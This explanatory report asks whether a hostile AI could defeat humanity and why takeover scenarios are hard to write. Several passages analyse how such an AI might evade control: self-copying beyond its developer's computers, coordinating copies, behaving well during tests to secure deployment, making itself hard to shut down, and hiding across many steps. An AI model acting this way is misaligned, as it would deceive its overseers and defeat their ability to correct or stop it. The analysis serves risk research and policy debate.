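# Why a capable AI would be hard to defend against, and whether a convincing scenario of AI defeating humanity can be written

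## What is being claimed, and why do people ask for a scenario?

Some researchers hold that a sufficiently capable AI would win a conflict with humanity, and many of them add that they cannot say in advance how. Specialists had argued over this claim for years before it reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from the AI developer Anthropic, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

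Colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In a reply included in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years.

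Hubinger's number was less of an outlier than it sounded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, set it beside a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified that humans lose control of advanced AI. (Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, though, and the survey question set no date.)

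Journalists then asked, in the words of Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The article answers with a handful of general possibilities, most of them qualified with "in theory". It also lists estimates of the probability of doom, from 99.99% by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" by the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

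Coxon's posts described what a future AI might be able to do, but not how it would end humanity. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him on coming systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Coxon seems to have accepted the criticism. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he wrote later that month that he needed to "work on" explaining this, and that "unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

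Coxon's finances and the size of his audience also drew a lot of attention, but they bear less on whether the claim is true than they might appear to. Critics accuse AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon answered, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. That is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, links the size of the audience to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, about a twentieth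 as many as Coxon's, but that difference doesn't show that the argument had improved.

### Would it, could it, and can anyone tell us how?

Superintelligence here means an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also records a stronger usage, in which a superintelligence surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The weaker meaning is enough for the argument.

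A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. This is broader than extinction, the only outcome that much of the public discussion considers. In an essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used "defeat" in a similarly broad sense, to mean that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". A takeover scenario is a written, step-by-step account of how a takeover could happen.

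Many AI catastrophes would not be takeovers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals, or the AI itself. If a government used AI to kill nearly everyone, the result would be as bad as anything Coxon fears, but the attackers would be human. The claim at issue here is about the case where the AI itself intends to kill.

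That claim combines three questions that are better kept separate: whether an AI would want to defeat humanity, whether it could if it wanted to, and whether anyone could tell us beforehand how it would happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has warned of the danger longer than almost anyone, answers the first two together. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. A reader can doubt this because they expect such an AI to be friendly, or because they expect a hostile one to lose, and the two doubts call for quite different evidence.

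The questions "could it?" and "would it?" also divide different people. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably to die out or lose its power permanently. The second expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everybody else. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without producing radically new capabilities that overturn military or political power. According to the paper, the first two camps agree that a superintelligence outside human control could outmanoeuvre any attempt to rein it in, but disagree about whether its builders will learn to control it in time. The dispute over "could it?" is therefore mostly between the third camp and the other two, which disagree with each other about "would it?"

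The rest of this report assumes a hostile AI for the sake of argument, and asks whether it could defeat humanity and whether anyone can explain how. Even a confident yes to the first question would not justify a figure like Hubinger's 10%, which also depends on the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in the next ten years and the chance that it turns out hostile.

People can also easily confuse the two remaining questions, whether an AI could win and whether anyone can describe how. Some sceptics reason that if nobody can describe how an AI would win, there is no good reason to think it could. Believers reject this inference. Amadori and colleagues report that people in the extinction camp think it is impossible to predict precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, but still forecast the end of human civilisation.

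### An old complaint

People were asking for a scenario long before Coxon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave an early and often repeated answer in which an AI starts with little more than an internet connection and ends up controlling advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery built at the scale of molecules. The story depends on a technology that nobody had, so a reader who doubted the technology had no reason to accept the ending.

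One of the most persistent critics was Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, or SIAI, until 2013, and Kruel wrote before the change. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he looked at the institute's chains of probability estimates and asked, "where is the data on which you base those estimations?" The estimates seemed to him to be based only on each other. He acknowledged that his own lack of education might be the problem, and said this was why he was asking.

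A later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, turned the complaint into an argument. Kruel set out five things that would all have to be true for an AI to improve itself explosively to far beyond human level. Rapid self-improvement would have to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible; it would have to be the default result of building a general AI; and humans would have to develop that AI quickly. The probability of the explosion is then the probability that all five hold together:

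P(explosion) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

Kruel argued that abstract analysis of the danger was bound to be shaky without a "concrete and grounded understanding" of what such an AI would be. He imagined sending a hundred of today's best scientists and military strategists back to fight the Roman Empire, each with a machine gun. The Romans would adapt, the ammunition would run out, and the visitors could not make more without the industrial civilisation they had left behind. In his view, people who say that an AI would think of something ignore that it would have to discover the thing, adapt it and manufacture it.

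Not all of Kruel's argument has lasted. The five premises concern a sudden jump in capability, and they count against a takeover only if a takeover needs such a jump. Kruel also thought that an AI could not hide a plan for world domination, since its creators could inspect its algorithms. But developers now train their models instead of writing them line by line, and inspecting the result does not reveal what a model intends. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, betting that methods for reliably diagnosing problems inside a model would arrive within five to ten years, which means they had not yet arrived. The demand for grounding still stands, because it is hard to know what one is agreeing to when a claim about the physical world gives no particulars.

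In 2014 MIRI more or less conceded that the particulars were missing when it published *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on LessWrong and asked the public to help it draw up a better list. It wanted ways for an AI to get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources, using technology that ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years. It asked people to limit their use of advanced nanotechnology, which ruled out relying on Yudkowsky's story. Partial ideas were welcome. The post acknowledged that one can reason a lot about takeover without any particular picture of it, but argued that concrete pictures would help with preparation and that a plausible one would probably motivate people more than an abstract argument does.

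Kruel answered with a list of his own posts. The first was titled "AI vs. humanity and the lack of concrete scenarios", and several further down were his attempts to write such scenarios.

Another commenter was blunter: "This looks like a request for scary stories." Anyone who wanted analysis, the commenter said, should begin with a couple of pages on the level of technology they were assuming, what the AI needs in order to run, and what it is after. Without those constraints, a contributor can make anything happen. Someone else illustrated the point with a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, no human clerk can compete, and it ends up running the finances of every big company and then the world. Spreadsheets later did that arithmetic without taking control of anything. The parody shows a real weakness in the genre, which is that a writer can give the AI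 sole access to a powerful future technology and then credit the AI's intelligence with the result.

One of MIRI's defenders in the thread thought that casual readers get stuck on the takeover step because they cannot visualise it, so even a rough example would help them, and rigour could come later. The sceptic asked whether this meant the forum was supplying "feedstock material for a Dark Arts exercise", "Dark Arts" being LessWrong's name for persuasion that works around a person's reason. A defender replied that governments regularly bring experts together to imagine worst cases in order to reduce the risk of them. The response was that MIRI is not a government and LessWrong is not a panel of experts. Someone else worried that a human bent on destruction could use a good suggestion too, so it might be unwise to post any that were not obvious. That is a respectable reason to keep public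 scenarios vague, but it is awkward because outsiders cannot tell whether a writer is holding back a scenario or does not have one.

The complaint continued after a 2023 open letter listed AI's dangers as rhetorical questions. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* objected that none of the questions outlined a specific pathway to extinction. By 2025, researchers who took the risk seriously were making the same objection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from present systems to a catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy because people kept answering warnings with "But how?". The best known of the longer scenarios is the story of Sable, a fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

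### What a scenario is for

Much of the bad temper in the 2014 thread came from people wanting different things from the same piece of writing. MIRI had asked for help with preparation and motivation, while the commenter who asked for two pages of assumptions wanted something he could check.

The most common purpose of a scenario is to persuade. Dakara and Pfau, in *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, define the genre as narratives that make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". Critch and Tsimerman openly hope to win public support for preventive measures. They also argue that published scenarios make the subject easier to raise, because the first person to bring it up in a meeting may feel like a crank even if everybody there privately finds such futures plausible. To persuade, a scenario needs steps that an ordinary reader can follow and believe, but it doesn't have to describe the most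 likely route, or even a likely one.

Persuasion may not require a scenario. Coxon's post had none, and it spread more widely than any worked-out story on the subject. Lichtenberg attributes much of that to timing, since the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year and was receptive to criticism of the industry. The post's reach also doesn't show that it convinced readers. Still, the episode is some evidence against MIRI's 2014 guess that concrete descriptions would be more persuasive than abstract claims.

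Someone who wants to prepare has less use for one gripping story than for many routes to catastrophe, including dull ones, each with enough causal detail to show where a person could step in and stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for more granular pathways for this reason, as a basis for designing assessments and mitigations. Forlini made a similarly practical complaint, that Coxon had failed to tell people what they were supposed to do. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every possible case, but only by logical division, starting with whether anyone intended the killing. That doesn't help a planner decide what to guard, and Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left solutions out.

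Other people want a scenario so they can test whether the claim is true. Vermeer (2025) took up that question in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article with the headline claim that a little mathematics shows "it wouldn't be that easy". ABC News describes a RAND report from the same year that examines particular routes, including nuclear war and engineered disease. The RAND researchers concluded that AI could not at present cause nuclear weapons to be used, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states built AI into their nuclear decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. In the report's scenario for engineered disease, humans still oversaw and carried out the attack, so it was not an AI takeover.

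A scenario meant to test the claim has to state its assumptions and be specific enough for an expert to identify any step that fails. Vivid writing doesn't help with this and may get in the way. If no expert could find a failing step, the scenario would show that a takeover is possible under its assumptions, but not how probable it is. A failed step, as in RAND's nuclear case, rules out only that route, and only for as long as the safeguards last. Believers can accept any number of such failures because they never expected a human author to find the route a superintelligence would take, so critics call the claim untestable.

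## What would make a capable AI harder to defend against than a human enemy?

Someone who says that an AI would win, but cannot say how, has to argue from what kind of opponent it would be. An enemy, unlike a natural hazard, looks for weaknesses in a defence. Raising a dike by a metre makes a town safer from the river, but an enemy would search for a badly built stretch. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky takes some comfort from the record on natural hazards. Civilisation has lasted for thousands of years, so asteroid strikes and other natural events that could end it must be rare. There is no such record for hostile AIs, and a long run of quiet years would mean less against an opponent that adapts to whatever people have done to stop it.

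Human enemies look for gaps too, and people have long fought them with some success. Because these enemies want things, people can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. The claim therefore has to be that an AI would be worse than a human enemy in particular ways. The usual candidates are speed, copying, coordination among the copies, breadth of knowledge, patience, and a place inside the systems that defenders rely on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists several of these among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and argues that the advantages grow as computing power grows. It also says that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

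### Thinking fast

Today's language models can read several books in seconds, and more hardware can make them think faster. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a forecasting project, predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At that speed, a committee that takes a week to agree on a response gives the AI the equivalent of almost a year to plan its next move. Any defence that depends on people noticing a problem, meeting and deciding what to do would suffer badly.

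But most work involves more than thinking. Concrete takes the same time to set however clever the builder is. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of the largest data centres takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by the end of the decade, the physical parts of research and development will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts.

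Deliberate delays also slow a fast thinker proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a project takes 100 days of searching for the right approach and 10 days of waiting for a permit. An AI that cuts the search to one day still needs 11 days, so thinking a hundred times faster makes the project only ten times faster. In simulations reported in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), compulsory authorisation delays slowed superintelligent agents disproportionately. However, an AI that deceived the official or got in without a permit would avoid the delay. Speed should therefore help an attacker most in contests that take place entirely inside computers, and least in anything that has to be physically built.

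### Many copies of one mind

Replacing a state's best codebreaker may take twenty years, but an AI's skill is stored in a file that can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy can include everything the AI has learned since it started running. If an AI could copy itself, deleting it would achieve little unless the defenders found every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists autonomous replication among the capabilities relevant to losing control of AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that an AI with this capability could spread beyond its developer's computers, where it would be harder to control.

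However, every copy of an AI needs hardware to run on, and ownership of that hardware is concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. In principle, a few owners could shut most of it down if they realised in time that they needed to and accepted the consequences. This would be a strong defence against hundreds of millions of copies, but a weaker one against a handful, which need much less hardware and would be easier to overlook.

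Copies of an AI would also share its flaws. An argument that fools one copy, or a bug that crashes it, will probably work on the rest. The developers would also have a copy of the enemy to study, which no general has ever had. They could put the same AI in the same situation a thousand times and watch what it does. An AI could reduce these weaknesses by training its copies into different specialists, which Genewein and colleagues expect digital minds to do quickly. But the more the copies differ, the less reason there is to assume that they would all stay on the same side.

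That assumption matters because human conspiracies often fail when members quarrel, talk or change sides, and police forces count on this. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible future in which huge numbers of nearly identical AIs share knowledge continuously and cooperate to an extreme degree, leaving a defender with no informers to recruit. They describe another in which very diverse AIs organise themselves through something like a market, and they say it is unclear what such societies would look like.

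A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* doubted that AIs with different owners could unite, since each company would be using AI-based oversight to keep its own AIs in line. The reply was that the essay covers only what AIs could do if they were aimed at defeating humanity, and leaves open whether such oversight would work. The reader then asked how AIs that did want to coordinate would trust each other, since the methods that would let them find and check allies would also help the people watching them. As an example, the reader asked whether a human could "just pretend to be an AI, and ask about the plans" if the AIs conspired by email.

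This objection gives reason to doubt that AIs could defeat humanity, as well as that they would. It is strongest against an alliance between AIs trained by rival companies. It is weaker against copies of a single AI, but even they would have to watch for impostors, since the developers can run copies too.

### Knowing everything, waiting, and being inside

Human defences are divided by profession. A bank's fraud team, for example, does not study the electricity grid. A human attacker who wants to combine many fields has to recruit people from each, and any recruit may reveal the plan. An AI that has memorised large parts of the internet may already have the knowledge those recruits would supply.

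Luuk gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Luuk divides an agent's effect on the world into what it can discover through intelligence, what it already knows how to do, and what it directly controls. In this analysis, a sudden takeover needs several conditions to hold at once, most of which depend on gaining know-how or control quickly rather than on intelligence alone. Much know-how has never reached the internet because people learned it by practice, so someone who had read every book on running a factory would still be a beginner at running one.

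Patience is a less obvious advantage. Guards get bored, and governments cut spending on threats that have not appeared. A computer can halt a program for any length of time and resume it unchanged. In his essay, Karnofsky imagines hostile AIs that mostly behave themselves while their numbers and responsibilities grow, like a population that avoids doomed revolts until it sees a real chance. But waiting is risky, because developers retire old models and may never run them again. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that people would keep building new AIs in the meantime, any of which might become a rival. An AI that expects to be superseded may have to act before it is ready, which would give defenders a better chance of catching it.

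A capable AI could already be inside the defender's systems, and this is the advantage with the least precedent in human warfare. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI to be part of many critical systems, including military ones, within a few years, because a country that held back would be dominated by its adversaries. They also quote the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warns that AIs could enmesh themselves in power grids and finance until people are less able to deactivate them. Human enemies plant spies, but they rarely run the other side's hospitals and payroll. If an AI runs them, the defender has to choose between leaving it in place and shutting down services that people need.

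*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models mathematically how a society might drift into dependence on AI. In the model, people who keep up skills that do not depend on AI have slightly fewer offspring in every normal generation, and benefit only when the AI systems fail. Natural selection can preserve some independence, but not necessarily enough for humans to stay in control. Because the model measures success in offspring, it illustrates an incentive and does not forecast how fast real institutions will change.

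This is also the advantage people have the most control over, since nobody has to connect an AI to a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a capable AI is dangerous only if humans also deploy it somewhere it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. RAND's finding about nuclear command shows that people sometimes withhold that access, but competition pushes them to grant it, as Aschenbrenner argues.

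AI depends on people too, because they operate the power stations, deliver the fuel and replace broken chips. One of Karnofsky's LessWrong readers thought that an AI without humans could keep running on existing chips and salvaged parts, for thirty years if necessary. Another replied that it would still need many thousands of human-shaped robots to maintain itself, and that a million would probably be enough. This dependence is a much stronger objection to extinction than to takeover in general, because an AI that had gained control over people could leave them working in the power stations.

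### Outnumbered by equals

Many sceptics stop listening when superintelligence is mentioned because they do not expect it, but Karnofsky argues that the danger does not depend on it. His essay assumes an AI that can do more or less whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. It also assumes that, "for some weird reason", such AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one could use the same computing power to run an enormous number of copies.

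For the numbers he drew on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power a transformative AI would take to train and to run. The unit is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

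That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research cheaper ways to run themselves, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by asking readers to imagine skilled humans on another planet, with a population about as large as ours, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about the AIs.

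As of 2026, no known training run comes close to the one he pictured. The largest that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one two-thousandth of his figure. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, closing that gap will take nearly five years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as its yardstick. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so by Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, it could host ten copies. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites have the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million by July 2026, although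 the count includes sites still under construction.

| Hardware or training run | Computing power | Copies at Karnofsky's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run | 10³⁰ FLOP | about 300 million for a year |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 160,000 for a year |
| Chips that OpenAI used, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | about 17 million |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | about 200 million |
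| All AI chips, July 2026 (rough) | 44 million H100-equivalents | about 440 million |

The last three rows assume that every chip runs at its full theoretical output. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running AI models achieve only 5% to 30% of that, which would cut 440 million copies to between 22 million and 130 million. The computing power needed to run each copy is also uncertain. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and using the central estimate would divide the numbers in those three rows by a further ten.

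The same Epoch AI article also makes an estimate by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It equates human thought to about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour working day, and also considers how many tokens a model uses on a job that takes a person an hour. Together these figures suggest that OpenAI could have run about 7 million "digital workers" in autumn 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Looking worldwide, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the total supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. At human thinking speed, that is between 60 million and 2.4 billion streams of thought. Capacity is also growing faster than the chip counts suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI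 agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The world's hardware could therefore plausibly run Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, if human-level AI needed as little computing power as he assumed. But it may need more. Epoch AI's digital workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs might each need much more computing power. Copies would also compete with other uses for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this point about AIs that do research, which would use up computing power that their own experiments need.

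AI copies also outnumber their opponents only if they act together, and the chips they run on belong to many owners and serve many customers. Karnofsky considers whether a balance of power among companies and governments would protect us, and answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That follows if the AIs coordinate, which he assumed at the start. His argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it depends more heavily on coordination as a result.

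### A hundred routes and twenty steps

A defender has to close every route, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose that there are 100 independent routes to a takeover and that each is closed with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them are closed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance of at least one opening, even though every single route looks almost perfectly safe. To have a 90% chance of closing them all, the defender would need to close each with probability 0.999.

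The attacker faces the same arithmetic if the plan is long. If it needs 20 steps, and each goes unnoticed with probability 0.9, the probability that they all do is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Both calculations treat every route and every step as independent, but real defences share causes of failure. Two routes may run through the same software, or past the same official who did not read the warning. If all 100 routes were always open or closed together, the probability that all were closed would be 0.99 instead of 0.37. Treating them as independent therefore exaggerates the chance of a gap, but it also hides how bad the remaining 1% of cases would be, with every route open at once.

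The 0.99 figure is doubtful against an opponent that searches for a way through. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from earlier floods, but the chance that a route stays closed depends on who is trying to get through it, and the hundred routes don't include those nobody has thought of. However, the calculation also leaves out the attacker's need to find the open route, and it might be caught while searching.

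The steps are also connected. An attacker that has gone unnoticed ten times is probably good at hiding, so its eleventh step is less risky than its first seemed. In the extreme case, the attacker either escapes notice at every step or is noticed at the first, and the whole plan stays hidden with probability 0.9. But clues can accumulate, which lowers the attacker's chances, because defenders who saw nothing odd in any single step may recognise the pattern after five. Defenders may also notice a step without stopping it. If they act in time on only half of what they notice, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 and all twenty with probability 0.36.

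If the attacker needs both an open route and twenty unnoticed steps along it, it succeeds with probability 0.63 × 0.12, or about 8%. Raising the chance of hiding each step from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this to about 52%. Adding more routes could increase it to at most about 12%, because that only raises the 0.63 towards 1. In this toy model, at least, the number of routes matters less than how reliably the AI can avoid being caught, and nobody can measure that reliability for an AI that does not exist yet.

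### No rehearsal, and perhaps no second try

People improve most defences by practising. Armies hold war games, and companies hire hackers to break into their networks. Someone has to play the enemy in these exercises, which is impossible if the enemy has abilities that nobody has. Developers can usefully test their defences against the best AI they have, but this doesn't show that the defences will hold against the more capable later AI that worries them. The AI may also recognise that it is being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that models which understand their situation may deceive strategically, for instance to make their deployment more likely, so good behaviour in a test could be part of a plan.

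In most fields, people learn from failures that they did not foresee in testing. After an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and the next aircraft is safer. People could not apply the lessons of an AI takeover, because a takeover is by definition lasting and they would be dead or no longer in charge. Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs, but he doubts that they would be enough. He observes that in civil wars and revolutions, people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see an opportunity to coordinate and win.

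The problem is smaller if failures vary in severity, because weaker and clumsier AIs may try things first and get caught, and people can learn from them. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind but doesn't expect them to make the world stop using AI. How much people learn from them will depend on whether later AIs fail in the same ways.

Like its human defenders, an attacking AI could not rehearse the conflict, and a failed attempt might unite people against it, so an AI that was unsure of winning would have a reason to hold back. Its position is still somewhat better than ours because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a digital mind with a perfect backup can lose almost nothing when it is destroyed. If a single copy survived a failed attempt, it could try again with what it had learned, though people would have learned something too.

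## How can anyone expect to lose without knowing how?

Anyone who plays chess against a good computer program expects to lose without knowing how. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer built only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers knew they had built it to win, but they could not have predicted its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue themselves by making the moves they predicted.

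Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. A person facing a more skilled agent becomes less sure of its exact moves but more sure of the result.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you confidently expect to arrive. You would expect the same even if your friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, and drives and knows the city well enough to get you there. In the case of a hostile AI, we already assume that it wants to defeat humanity, so the argument is about whether it is capable enough to do so.

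### Characters cleverer than their authors

Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes his account and adds Yudkowsky's better-known rephrasing, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

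Authors can cheat a little by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, planting a useful object three chapters before the character needs it, or declaring that a plan that sounds good also works. Anyone writing a takeover scenario can do the same, but the last trick is the most dangerous there because a sceptical reader wants to know whether the plan would work.

### A forecast with no chess in it

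Chess organisations measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when the player does worse. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best engines (chess-playing programs) are above 3600, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Taking 3600 as the engine's rating, the gap is 718 points:

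E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 1 ÷ 63.4 ≈ 0.016

Carlsen at his best would therefore expect about 1.6 points from a hundred games, or roughly three draws and 97 defeats.

The exact figure is somewhat doubtful because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and people against other people, so the two sets of ratings are not quite on the same scale. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, give an engine a 99.9% chance of winning each game at a gap of 700 points, whereas the formula gives it an expected score of about 98%. Carlsen should expect to lose heavily on either figure.

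The formula uses only the two players' ratings, which summarise who has beaten whom, so somebody who had never seen a game of chess could make the forecast. But knowing that one side is better is not enough to forecast a rout, because the forecast depends heavily on the size of the gap. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect only 64% of the points.

### Two kinds of surprise

An unpredictable opponent isn't necessarily a strong one. If two players both move at random, an onlooker can't predict the moves or the winner. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that if a competent player faces someone who moves at random, the random moves are still impossible to predict, but the competent player will almost certainly win. So you can't infer anything about the result from being unable to predict an opponent's moves unless you also know something about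 the opponent's skill.

Arbital makes the difference precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down the probability you give each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are then the same for both programs, but you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue.

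A surprising move also has different implications depending on which program plays it. Deep Blue plays a move only if it calculates that the move is better than every alternative, including the one you thought best. If it plays a move to which you gave a 1% chance, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the random draw has probably produced a blunder. You can draw these conclusions only if you already know which program is playing. People who saw a real AI do something bizarre would have to work out whether it was a mistake or part of a plan.

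### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

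This rules out perfect prediction but allows a lot of imperfect prediction, as Yampolskiy accepts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that a strong version of the chess engine Leela picked the same move as amateur players about 40% of the time, and that no version matched them more than 46% of the time. An amateur who expected Leela to make the move he would make himself would be right about two times in five and would still lose.

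Some moves are also worth much more than others. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, set two weakened engines against each other, both with a rating of 1500, about the level of a person who is no longer a beginner. White could take advice from an engine with a rating of 3190 on a handful of moves at most, from one to five depending on the arrangement. The average scores, over a million games for each arrangement, were:

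| Advice to White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move, at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two moves, at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

Knowing what a far stronger player would do is thus very valuable at a couple of critical moments and nearly worthless at a random one. By analogy, people might predict most of a hostile AI's actions and still gain little if they missed the ones that decided the conflict. Predicting only a few actions could help them a lot if they could tell which moments were critical.

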